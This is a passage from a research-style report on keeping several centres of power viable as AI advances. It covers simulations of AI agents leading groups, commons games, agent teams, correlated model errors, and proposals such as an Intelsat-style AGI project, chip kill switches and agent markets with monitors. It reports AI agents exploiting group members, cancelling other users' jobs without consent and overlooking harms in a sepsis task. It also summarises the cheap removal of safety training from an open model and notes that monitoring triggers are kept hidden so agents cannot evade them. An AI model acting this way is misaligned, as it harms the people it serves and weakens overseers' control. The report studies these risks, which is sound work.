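| 3 | 0.93 | 1.96 | 15.8 |
| 7 | 0.74 | 1.96 | 2.26 |
| 8 | 0.73 | 1.96 | 1.70 |
| 30 | 0.63 | 1.96 | 0.11 |

A group of 30 would burden its members least if the centre behaved well, but the centre would have almost no reason to. The threat of members leaving deters the centre from exploiting them only in groups of seven or fewer. Dividing 30 agents into groups of three to seven requires five to ten centres.

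The American police studies suggested that different tasks suit different scales. In this model, even a single task needs several centres, because leaders have less reason to treat members well as their group grows.

A longer lock-in makes the problem worse. The centre collects from the member for longer, and its own loss starts later.

| Lock-in (rounds) | Largest accountable group | Fewest centres for 30 agents |
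|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 2 |
| 5 | 7 | 5 |
| 10 | 5 | 6 |
| 20 | 3 | 10 |

With a lock-in of 40 rounds, the largest accountable group would have two members, which is too few to be worth joining, so no arrangement would be both attractive and accountable. Poor detection also shrinks the largest accountable group. If an exploited member notices and leaves only half the time, the largest accountable group under a five-round lock-in falls from seven members to five.

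### What thirty AI agents did

*The Delegation Dilemma* also reports ten simulations of this game, each with 30 agents running on GPT-6 Luna, a small OpenAI model. Five runs began with one centre in charge of everyone, and five with every agent independent. Each run lasted 20 periods of five rounds. After each period, exploited members had to leave their centre, other members could leave, and free agents could volunteer to lead or could join someone else.

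Several centres formed in each of the ten runs. In 117 of the 200 periods, at least two groups of three to seven members existed at once. But no run stabilised. Agents joined large groups to save money, the centres exploited them, the exploited agents left, and new groups formed. Some groups reached 14 members before they broke up.

| | Began with one centre | Began independent |
|---|---|---|
| Periods with at least two groups of three to seven | 55 of 100 | 62 of 100 |
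| Agents' time spent in groups of three to seven | 24.6% | 29.2% |
| Members' time under exploitation, after the first period | 52.9% | 42.2% |
| Centres' share of the gains from forming groups | 104.4% | 91.9% |

The outcome was worse than the figure of 117 periods suggests, since agents spent only about a quarter of their time in groups of the right size. Centres also kept nearly all the savings. A share above 100% means members were collectively worse off than if they had stayed independent. The runs that began without a ruler went somewhat better, but five runs of each kind are too few to be confident about the difference.

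The agents kept rebuilding several centres after each collapse, which is one test of whether a polycentric order survives. The game's rules made this easier than it would be in the real world, because no centre could abolish another or force members to stay past the lock-in.

### Why leaving was a weak threat

In the model, nobody replaces a member who leaves, but in the simulations centres could recruit new members and some former members could return. If a newcomer fills the empty place after five rounds, the centre's loss in a group of seven falls from 2.26 to 0.11, while it still gains 1.96 from exploitation. Exploitation would then leave the centre better off in every group large enough to be worth joining.

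A more capable model seemed to take more account of this. The researchers showed GPT-6 Sol 1,988 decisions that Luna's centres had faced, with the same information. Sol started exploiting at least one more member in 42% of them, compared with 32% for Luna. The two were almost equally willing to lead, with Sol volunteering 99% of the time and Luna 97%. In the 440 cases where only Sol chose to exploit, Luna's explanations were mostly about the higher costs after members left, while Sol's were mostly about replacements.

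Sol's reasoning fits the game better, since replacements did arrive. However, a model's explanation may not describe what caused its choice. Sol's decisions also had no effect on the runs. If Sol had controlled the centres, members might have learned to avoid them.

How easily a departing member can be replaced also matters outside the game. Los Angeles County could not easily find another city to replace Lakewood as a customer. A platform with a hundred million users is barely affected when one leaves, so the freedom to leave gives that user little leverage.

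### What assigned payoffs can show

The prompt instructed every agent to maximise its own payoff and stated that all the others were doing the same. Fairness, reputation and law did not count towards the payoff. The prompt called exploitation "alternative treatment", a neutral name. High rates of exploitation under these instructions are poor evidence that either model would abuse authority in a real job, where it might be instructed to serve the members.

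Such simulations are better for comparing rules while the agents stay the same, and for finding flaws that a rule's designers missed. The model left out replacement, and the simulation showed how much replacement mattered.

The thresholds depend on numbers the researchers chose. If exploitation brought in 0.2 per round instead of 0.4, groups of ten would be accountable and three centres would be enough for 30 agents. If giving up control lowered an agent's payoff by 0.9 instead of 0.6, a group would need at least ten members to be worth joining, but a group that large would not be accountable. Nobody has measured these quantities for a real city or company, so the minimum of five centres is a result about this game only.

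All 30 agents also ran on the same model, and no centre could acquire a better model, use force or change the rules. The simulations therefore provide little evidence on whether several centres can survive when one becomes much more capable than the rest.

### Equals, bosses and kings

Other researchers have tested whether AI agents can preserve a shared resource. Much of this work starts from GovSim, a simulation introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024). According to *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), five agents running on the same model each decide privately how much to harvest every month, and the resource lasts only if they leave enough of it. In 2024 even the best model preserved it in fewer than 54% of runs. Agents that could not communicate overused it by 22%.

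In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) varied how much power each agent had. Four agents share a pool of $120 for up to twelve rounds. After each round, whatever they leave doubles, up to the original $120. In one version, all four are equal and can take up to $30 a round. In the others, one agent moves last, after seeing what the rest took. That agent is either a "boss", who has the same $30 limit, or a "king", who can take everything that remains. The table covers six models with five runs each.

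| Power structure | Runs in which the pool lasted twelve rounds |
|---|---|
| Four equals | 27 of 30 |
| Three workers and a boss | 14 of 30 |
| Three peasants and a king | 7 of 30 |
| Three peasants and a king who can lie about the pool's size | 4 of 30 |

Many of the kings also took so much that they reduced their own earnings. Each agent earns a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what everyone leaves. If the peasants took nothing, a king who emptied the pool would earn 40 once, while a king who took half of it would earn 35 in every round. With GPT-4o as king, the pool survived all five runs of the basic king game. The pool never survived with GPT-5, a more advanced model, as king.

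Much of the damage from unequal power here came from bad planning, and the models in the table are well behind the best ones of late 2026. A king who planned better would have reason to preserve the pool, but still no reason to leave the peasants a fair share.

### Can AI agents make their own laws?

Long-lasting fisheries and irrigation systems usually give users a say in the rules. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) let five AI agents govern a simulated fishery by writing laws as short computer programs and passing them by majority vote. Across eight models, when there was enough fish for everyone, the share of runs that lasted without any agent starving rose from 52.5% to 75%. The increase is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons in the study.

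Lawmaking barely helped when the fishery could eventually feed only four of the five.

| Arrangement under scarcity | Runs that lasted without starvation |
|---|---|
| No laws | 0% |
| Laws by majority vote | 2.5% |
| One agent can enact laws alone | 15% |
| Majority vote, with a shared reserve at the start | 27.5% |

The agents could have expelled one member so that the others had enough. They often drafted laws to do this but usually voted them down. When one agent had sole power to enact laws, the others could no longer block them, but this did not save most communities. The reserve worked mainly because the agents used it to feed everyone.

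The votes were also easy to sway. Rehm repeatedly put versions of the same expulsion law to a vote. Voters approved it 8% of the time when a preview named the member who would be expelled immediately, and 55% when the expulsion would happen later and the preview showed no one being expelled. Showing voters the full code did not close the gap. Whoever prepared the summaries for such voters would have a great deal of what Morrison and colleagues call framing power, even if they could not vote themselves.

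### One coordinator or an agent for each person?

A single centre can do better when many people's requests compete. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one AI coordinator serving everyone with a team in which each person had their own agent. The 77 scenarios covered a shared computing budget, a queue for software changes, a clinic's calendar, and group orders or bookings. The table gives results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 when the separate agents could message one another.

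| Shared resource and measure | Opus 5: coordinator / separate agents | Sonnet 5: coordinator / separate agents |
|---|---|---|
| Computing budget, share of best possible value | 64% / 30% | 32% / 12% |
| Software queue, share of best possible value | 92% / 81% | 93% / 78% |
| Clinic, urgent patient booked and displaced patient rebooked | 84% / 71% | 74% / 65% |

For group orders and bookings, the coordinator honoured one person's special request about twice as often as the separate agents did.

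Agents in larger teams were less likely to act. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% when four users shared the computing budget to 10% when 16 did. Agents on OpenAI's and Alibaba's models cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually produced more total value than runs in which agents respected other users' authority.

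Clear shared rules removed much of the coordinator's advantage. In the software queue, Opus 5 agents that knew the order of priority reached about 97% of the best possible value, with or without a leader. In the clinic, instructions such as booking urgent patients the same day raised the separate Opus 5 agents to 95%, though the same instructions might have improved the coordinator too. Separate agents can evidently coordinate well without a leader if someone gives them good rules, as the researchers did here.

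The coordinator also had no interests of its own. The centres in *The Delegation Dilemma* had different goals from their members and kept almost all the gains for themselves. A group choosing between one coordinator and many agents has to weigh the waste from poor coordination against the risk that the coordinator serves itself.

### When nobody owns the problem

Dividing work can be dangerous even under one manager. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of a manager and eight coders, all using the same model. One task was to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions required the software to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost below $1,000 per patient, which was impossible.

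Teams using Claude Mythos Preview had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and at most five for two less capable models. But greater capability did not always make teams less safe. When the task was to recommend news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17.

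The coders tended to stay within their own part of the program. Teams tested the complete system less often than single agents did, noticed fewer harmful results, and were less likely to fix those they noticed. These differences accounted for 84% of the gap in the sepsis task but explained the news results less well.

These teams were not polycentric, since the coders had no authority of their own. Blurred responsibility is a known weakness of polycentric systems, but in this experiment it also arose under a single centre. Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help. The best remedy combined a written safety standard with one coder who had authority to change any part of the program for safety reasons. Separate centres could create a body with similarly narrow powers, as the cities around Los Angeles did to deal with smog.

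### Many centres that run on one model

Suppose five agencies must all approve a dangerous experiment, and each wrongly approves 10% of such experiments. If their mistakes are independent, all five will wrongly approve one in 100,000. If they all rely on the same model and it makes the same mistakes for each of them, all five will wrongly approve one in ten. Each agency would still have the legal power to refuse, but they would all refuse the same experiments.

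*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) tested a simple version of this problem. Nine agents each had one job to finish and one last chance to choose between two servers. One server could complete six jobs, and the other could complete two. All nine agents saw the same proof that the larger server, which an old report listed as down, was working again. With four of the five models tested, all or nearly all the agents chose the larger server. When all nine chose it, only six jobs were completed and the smaller server stood idle.

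The researchers then gave each agent a different random number, with no instructions for using it. Groups running on GPT-6.1 Sol completed an average of 7.25 of 8 jobs, up from 6, and groups running on Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite also averaged 7.25, up from about 5. When all nine agents got the same number, the Sol groups did worse than with no number. Agents running on Claude Haiku 5.5 didn't use the numbers. Centres that share a model may therefore act more independently if they have different information, but this depends on the model.

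### How independent are different models?

Using several models helps less than their number suggests, because their errors tend to be correlated. If k voters' errors have an average correlation of ρ, their votes are equivalent to about k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent votes. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) measures this for small models answering factual questions, and *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) does so for larger models judging whether one sentence follows from another.

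| Voters | Correlation of errors | Worth in independent votes |
|---|---|---|
| Ten agents on one small model | 0.70 | 1.4 |
| Ten agents on different small models | 0.40 | 2.2 |
| Nine larger models from seven families | 0.39 | 2.2 |

Adding voters hardly helps, because at a correlation of 0.39 even a million would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6 independent ones. In Kohli's test, all nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions. If the models were independent, the expected number would be less than one.

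Models from different companies can still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on over 99% of the questions both got wrong. More accurate models also tended to share more of their errors. If every centre switches to the best models available, the centres could become more alike even without a monopoly supplier.

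Some agreement is unavoidable, since a hard question can mislead anyone. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement one would expect. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. But when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction, so independent forecasters' errors would also be somewhat correlated. Kohli adjusted for question difficulty and found that difficulty explained only about 7% of the panel's shortfall in accuracy, or 13.5% with a finer measure.

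Models that share factual errors may still use power differently. Luna and Sol come from the same company, yet they agreed on whether to begin exploitation in only 66% of matched cases. Given how often each chose to begin it, they would have agreed in 53% of cases by chance.

Centres can also choose models for their differences. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared how 38 models constructed their answers to open-ended questions, then picked groups of five that constructed them differently. Under majority vote, these groups gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than other equally capable groups. Begin and colleagues reduced the correlation among copies of one model from 0.60 to 0.44 by giving them different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert. Agencies with different legal duties might get some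 of the same benefit.

When separate centres of authority disagree, each can still act on its own view, whereas a panel that votes discards a correct minority answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%. Yet for 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the models was right. Having separate centres does not protect against a mistake that harms everyone before the centres can compare results.

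## Which arrangements could keep several centres viable?

Most plans for keeping several centres of power still leave something under central control, such as a regulator, a register of AI agents or a switch that can stop dangerous chips. The plans differ in what they divide, which threat they address and how they could fail.

| Arrangement | What it distributes | What stays central | Threat it answers | How it could fail |
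|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several Western AGI projects | Control of the leading models | Regulation by one government | Dictatorship built on one project | Racing, or theft from the weakest project |
| One project shared by allies | Votes, data centres, pieces of the model | All frontier training | World domination by one country | The strongest member seizes it |
| Open-weight models | Copies of models | Chips, and often the best models | Dependence on a few suppliers | Attackers download them too |
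| Shared public computing | Time on large machines | The machines | Exclusion of those who can't buy chips | The owner cuts users off |
| Interoperability and competition law | The ability to change supplier | Standards and enforcement | Monopoly | Large firms capture the regulator |
| Defensive technology | Protection against attack | Very little | Conquest, plague, hacking | Attack improves faster |
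| Agent markets with built-in checks | Tasks and resources | Identity records, emergency stops | Groups of agents that nobody controls | Someone captures the checks |
| A federal scheme for AI | Local vetoes, competing developers | Oversight, banned uses | Domination by any one actor | Committees multiply and decide little |

### One Western AGI project or several?

Some plans for governing AI would merge the leading Western developers into a single project. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) concludes, with little confidence, that this would probably do more harm than good.

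A merger would end most racing among Western companies, but regulation could also slow such a race. Competition also has some safety benefits, since companies that want to look responsible have a reason to publish safety research and find faults in one another's models. By pooling chips, a merger might lengthen the American lead over China and leave more time to slow down at a dangerous moment. But China might respond by merging its own developers, trying harder to steal the American model, or blockading Taiwan.

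The risk of theft is a better argument for merging. If five projects each have a 10% chance of losing their model to thieves, there is a 41% chance that at least one will. A single project could spend more on security than any of the five, though it would also attract more determined attackers. Forethought therefore expects a merger to reduce the risk from weaker thieves more than the risk from China.

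Its main concern about a merger is that it would concentrate power. The merged project would have no competitor with the expertise to expose a secret loyalty in its models, and none to push it to sell its best models. The project could let many companies adapt its models and compete to sell access, but it could later withdraw that permission. A company in a competitive market has a stronger reason to keep selling, because it loses customers if it stops.

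This is a good reason to prefer several projects, but those projects also need to be independent of their government. In June 2026, de facto licensing let the US Commerce Department cut off all users' access to a developer's two best models. A government that could do this to every developer might be able to steer all of them.

### A shared project modelled on Intelsat

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers what happens if AGI leads quickly to superintelligence. The board of the first AGI project would decide which goals the AI follows, and the AI might soon give the project a decisive strategic advantage. The board would then be a world government in practice, whatever its founders had intended. Forethought sees this possibility as a reason for several democratic governments to run the project under temporary rules. It also favours fixed voting shares, because AI could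 make rapid population growth possible, and one vote per person would reward whichever country created the most citizens, including digital ones.

The proposed model is Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States chose to share the project even though it could have built the network alone. Under the interim agreement of 1964, the United States had 60.1% of the votes, but fourteen kinds of important decision also needed votes from allies. The members had to renegotiate, and from 1973 the new agreement capped the American share at 40%. Intelsat later faced competition from domestic and regional satellite systems, then from fibre-optic cables, and it became a private company in 2001.

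Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts this design. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. All members would ban frontier training outside the project. The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to settle most questions alone. Major decisions, such as setting the AI's goals or releasing a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so any four founders could block such a decision.

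The founders' rule may matter more than the two-thirds vote. Outside investors could buy 23% of the equity, but any companies among them would get no votes. If companies bought all 23% and only the remaining shares counted, the United States would hold 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%, enough to meet the two-thirds requirement alone.

Half the data centres would be on American soil, so the design also has to guard against an American takeover. The leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres. Each founder would also hold an encrypted piece of the model, and six of the nine would have to agree to decrypt the model. These precautions are sensible, but nobody has tested them against a superpower. Operators normally have to decrypt a model to run it, and an insider could copy it then. A government might also disconnect the kill switches in buildings it controls.

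Intelsat gave its members free access to its inventions and technical data. One suggestion in an online discussion of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* is that an AGI project modelled on Intelsat should share less and require strict security from members and contractors. Another point raised there is that membership gives countries less reason to develop frontier AI themselves. That would slow the spread of dangerous models, but it would also leave fewer independent developers if the project went wrong.

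The American share of Intelsat fell partly because the United States had agreed in advance to renegotiate. The AGI proposal has a similar deadline, five years after AGI or 2045, whichever comes first. But a superintelligence might help its owner prevent rivals, which a satellite network did not. If one member gained control of the superintelligence in the first year, five years could be far too long to wait to renegotiate.

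### Does wider access spread danger?

Some arrangements can widen access without merging or dividing developers. Open-weight models already do this, though they lag a few months behind the leading closed models. Shared public computing helps universities and small countries that cannot afford enough chips, but its owner can still exclude them. Competition law can stop a company from buying its rivals or favouring its own services.

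Interoperability makes it easier to leave a supplier. If AI agents from different companies use the same communication standards, a city can replace one agent without rebuilding everything connected to it. But Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, warn that the same standards let agents combine their skills. Before anyone noticed, many limited agents might form a "patchwork AGI" with abilities that none of them has alone.

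The main objection to wide access is that it gives dangerous capabilities to people who will misuse them. A company can block a customer who asks for help with a weapon, but it cannot recall a model that the customer has downloaded. Safety training is a weak barrier once a model has been downloaded. *BadLlama* (Gade, Lermen and colleagues, 2023) reports removing it from one of Meta's open models for less than $200 while keeping the model's general abilities. Even if only a tiny share of users were malicious, they could then cause a catastrophe, which is the concern behind the Vulnerable World Hypothesis.

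Supporters of open models reply that a model should be judged by the harm it adds to what people could already do with a search engine or a textbook. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the research and found too little evidence to say how large that added harm was. Models have become far more capable since then, so this finding offers little reassurance now. Developers can also leave dangerous knowledge out of a model's training data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by filtering out text related to biological threats. The model resisted extensive attempts to teach it that material afterwards but could still use dangerous information that a user supplied.

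Neither side's evidence justifies one rule for all models. In computer security, defenders can use an open model to find flaws and send the fix to millions of machines. Protecting people against a new pathogen is much harder. It would therefore make sense to release most models openly, give defenders early access to those that are good at hacking, and withhold those that would give substantial help with biological weapons. Whoever decides which models to withhold could also use that power to protect the leading companies from competition.

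### Making defence easier

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, accepts part of this objection. In *d/acc* (2025) he argues that spreading technology without regard to defence risks either a catastrophe or a ruler who takes permanent control by offering protection. He proposes accelerating technologies that protect people without giving more power to a central authority. Like Assadi, he thinks small communities do best where defence is easy, as in mountainous Switzerland.

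He illustrates this with an imaginary pandemic in 2042. Buildings filter their air, and pocket testers can detect the virus within a day or so of its identification. About 60% of people wear a mask when a tester beeps and stay at home if they are infected, and the disease dies out. Suppose filtering has already reduced the number of people each patient infects to 1.8. If the 60% who take these precautions infect three-quarters fewer people, the number falls to 0.99, and the outbreak shrinks without compulsory measures.

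Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Users can check these proofs themselves, so they can benefit from a leading company's AI without trusting the company. But the proofs cover only particular properties, and an attacker can look for a weakness elsewhere.

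Many defensive tools make little money, especially if their makers give away the designs. *d/acc* therefore calls for new ways to fund them and for legal liability. One unusual proposal would make equipment owners liable if an AI hijacks their equipment and causes a catastrophe. This would encourage hospitals and laboratories to secure their machines, but it would be harsh on owners who had taken reasonable care.

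Buterin takes seriously the criticism that AGI could arrive within about three years, before these defences are ready. The programme also does little about gradual disempowerment, because better locks and vaccines can protect people from attack but do not give governments or employers any reason to need those people.

### Markets of agents with built-in checks

*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), by Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposes putting AI agents into controlled markets, which it calls sandbox economies. These markets would have four layers of protection: market rules, safety requirements for each agent, constant monitoring, and outside regulation. The paper uses "permeability" to mean how much events in a sandbox economy and events in the human economy can affect each other. A completely sealed market would be safe but useless, so people have to watch the points of contact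 between the two economies.

Four layers are much safer than one only if they make different mistakes. If the agents, the monitors and the AI judges that settle disputes all ran on similar models, every layer could miss the same dangerous action, as could agencies that all rely on one model.

The market would tie each agent's identity to a legal owner, charge agents for costs they impose on others, and slow or stop trading when activity looked dangerous. Agents would also have to deposit a bond before taking high-risk work, and would lose it if an overseer found that they had acted maliciously or negligently. Suppose an agent could gain $1 million by cheating, and would lose both the gain and the bond if caught. A $1 million bond removes the expected profit from cheating if the chance of detection is 50%, but the bond has to be $4 million if the chance is 20%. Poor detection therefore favours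 rich owners, who can afford large bonds, and undermines the limits on monopoly that Tomašev and colleagues also want.

Whoever ran the market would have great power over its members, because they could shut an agent out by revoking its identity. Tomašev and colleagues admit that powerful people, or a patchwork AGI, could capture the central infrastructure and use it as a weapon. They want several independent overseers, but they would keep the exact triggers for intervention secret so that agents can't work around them. That secrecy makes it harder for honest members to tell whether an overseer is treating them fairly. A court or auditor outside the market would therefore need to see the triggers, even if the agents could not.

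### A federal scheme and the laws of 2026

*The Digital Gorilla* treats some AI systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, states and enterprises. Its remedy borrows from American federalism. Communities could veto the use of an algorithm in their area, public, private and open-source developers would compete, and AI's authority to make decisions would expire unless renewed. A small central layer would include oversight bodies with subpoena power and could bar AI from some decisions, such as criminal sentencing.

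The expiry rule is especially useful because a central power lapses unless it is justified again. The fourth actor is less convincing as a separate check. An AI that a company owns and can retrain is unlikely to restrain that company, much as offices under one party boss did not restrain one another. A local veto lets a town keep an algorithm out of its benefits office, but it can't protect the town from a dangerous model trained elsewhere.

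American states have already created some overlap. The table draws on The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) and, for the Illinois audits, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

| Law | Takes effect | Main duties for large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report incidents within 15 days |
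| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

So far the overlap mostly adds scrutiny. A developer that reports an incident to New York within 72 hours can easily meet California's deadline too, and an audit for Illinois may reveal problems that matter everywhere. If one state repealed its law, the others would still apply. The three laws are broadly compatible, although *The Digital Gorilla* describes existing AI rules as an incoherent patchwork. A serious conflict would arise if one authority required a developer to publish something that another required it to keep secret.

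These rules have gaps. The Illinois audits start in 2028, and the leading models may change several times before then. New York's law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it could miss a small company with a very capable model. A threshold based on training costs could also miss capable models. *d/acc* notes that California's earlier bill, SB-1047, applied to models that cost over $100 million to train, while the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 reportedly cost $6 million. It adds that governments usually exempt their own armed forces, which may be the most likely source of a catastrophe.

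Congress has not filled these gaps. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and would leave stronger state laws in place. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release, while Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Without a statute, developers still face federal intervention with few clear limits.

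Europe shows that a larger authority can also be slow. The EU's AI Act sorts systems by how people use them, and *The Digital Gorilla* criticizes it for focusing too little on who controls the underlying models. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. California's law was already in force by then, so one authority's delay did not stop another from acting. But the laws cover different things, so a safety framework published in California does little to help a European harmed by a high-risk system.

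### Who restrains a narrow central body?

A mixed design centralizes control of the most dangerous things and divides control of the rest among several centres. It works best when the dangerous things are scarce and physical, such as enriched uranium or advanced chips, because people can't copy these as they can a model.

Buterin proposes a way to pause AI hardware. Industrial AI chips would run only if three international bodies, at least one with no military ties, signed a permit every week. The same signatures would cover every chip, so the bodies could stop all of them or none. The aim is to be able to cut the world's computing power by 90–99% for a year or two without affecting consumer devices.

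The bodies would have to restrain one another. Suppose each has a 5% chance of refusing to sign for no good reason in a given year, and a 10% chance of having been captured by someone who will make it sign even in an emergency.

| Signatures needed to keep chips running | Chance of an unjustified stop | Chance that captured bodies prevent a justified stop |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 14% | 0.1% |
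| Any two | 0.7% | 2.8% |

Buterin's rule requires approval from all three bodies, which protects well against capture but lets any one of them stop the world's AI by mistake or hold it to ransom. Requiring only two approvals makes a mistaken shutdown or ransom much less likely, but it makes capture more dangerous. Both calculations assume that the bodies are independent, so one government must not be able to appoint or pressure all of them.

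The design passes the refusal test if the bodies can decide only whether chips run. Developers could not refuse a pause, but they would keep control of their products and research. If a body could withhold its signature until a company changed its models, the body's narrow power would become a general one.

Exit and appeal are weaker. A country could leave only by making its own advanced chips, which very few could do while TSMC dominates manufacturing. If all three signatures were necessary, nobody could overrule a body that refused to sign. The design would need a court that could order a new vote or replace the officials responsible, and the three bodies must not appoint its judges.

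The pause does best on the abolition test. Because a stop affects every chip, no country could use it to shut down a rival while its own systems kept running. This protection would fail if an army secretly had chips without the control, because a pause would leave that army far ahead. Inspectors would therefore need access to military data centres, which governments would probably resist more than any other part of the scheme.

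The prospects for recovery look good after a short pause, because developers would still have their staff, chips and models. A long pause would become harder to enforce as better algorithms let people do more with the remaining computing power. At the pace Ho and colleagues estimated, these improvements would make up for a tenfold cut in computing power in about 15 months and a hundredfold cut in about 31, though research would probably slow down too. Recovery would be harder under the shared AGI project. It would ban rival frontier projects from the start, so if one member took it over, the others would have to build a competitor from much further behind.
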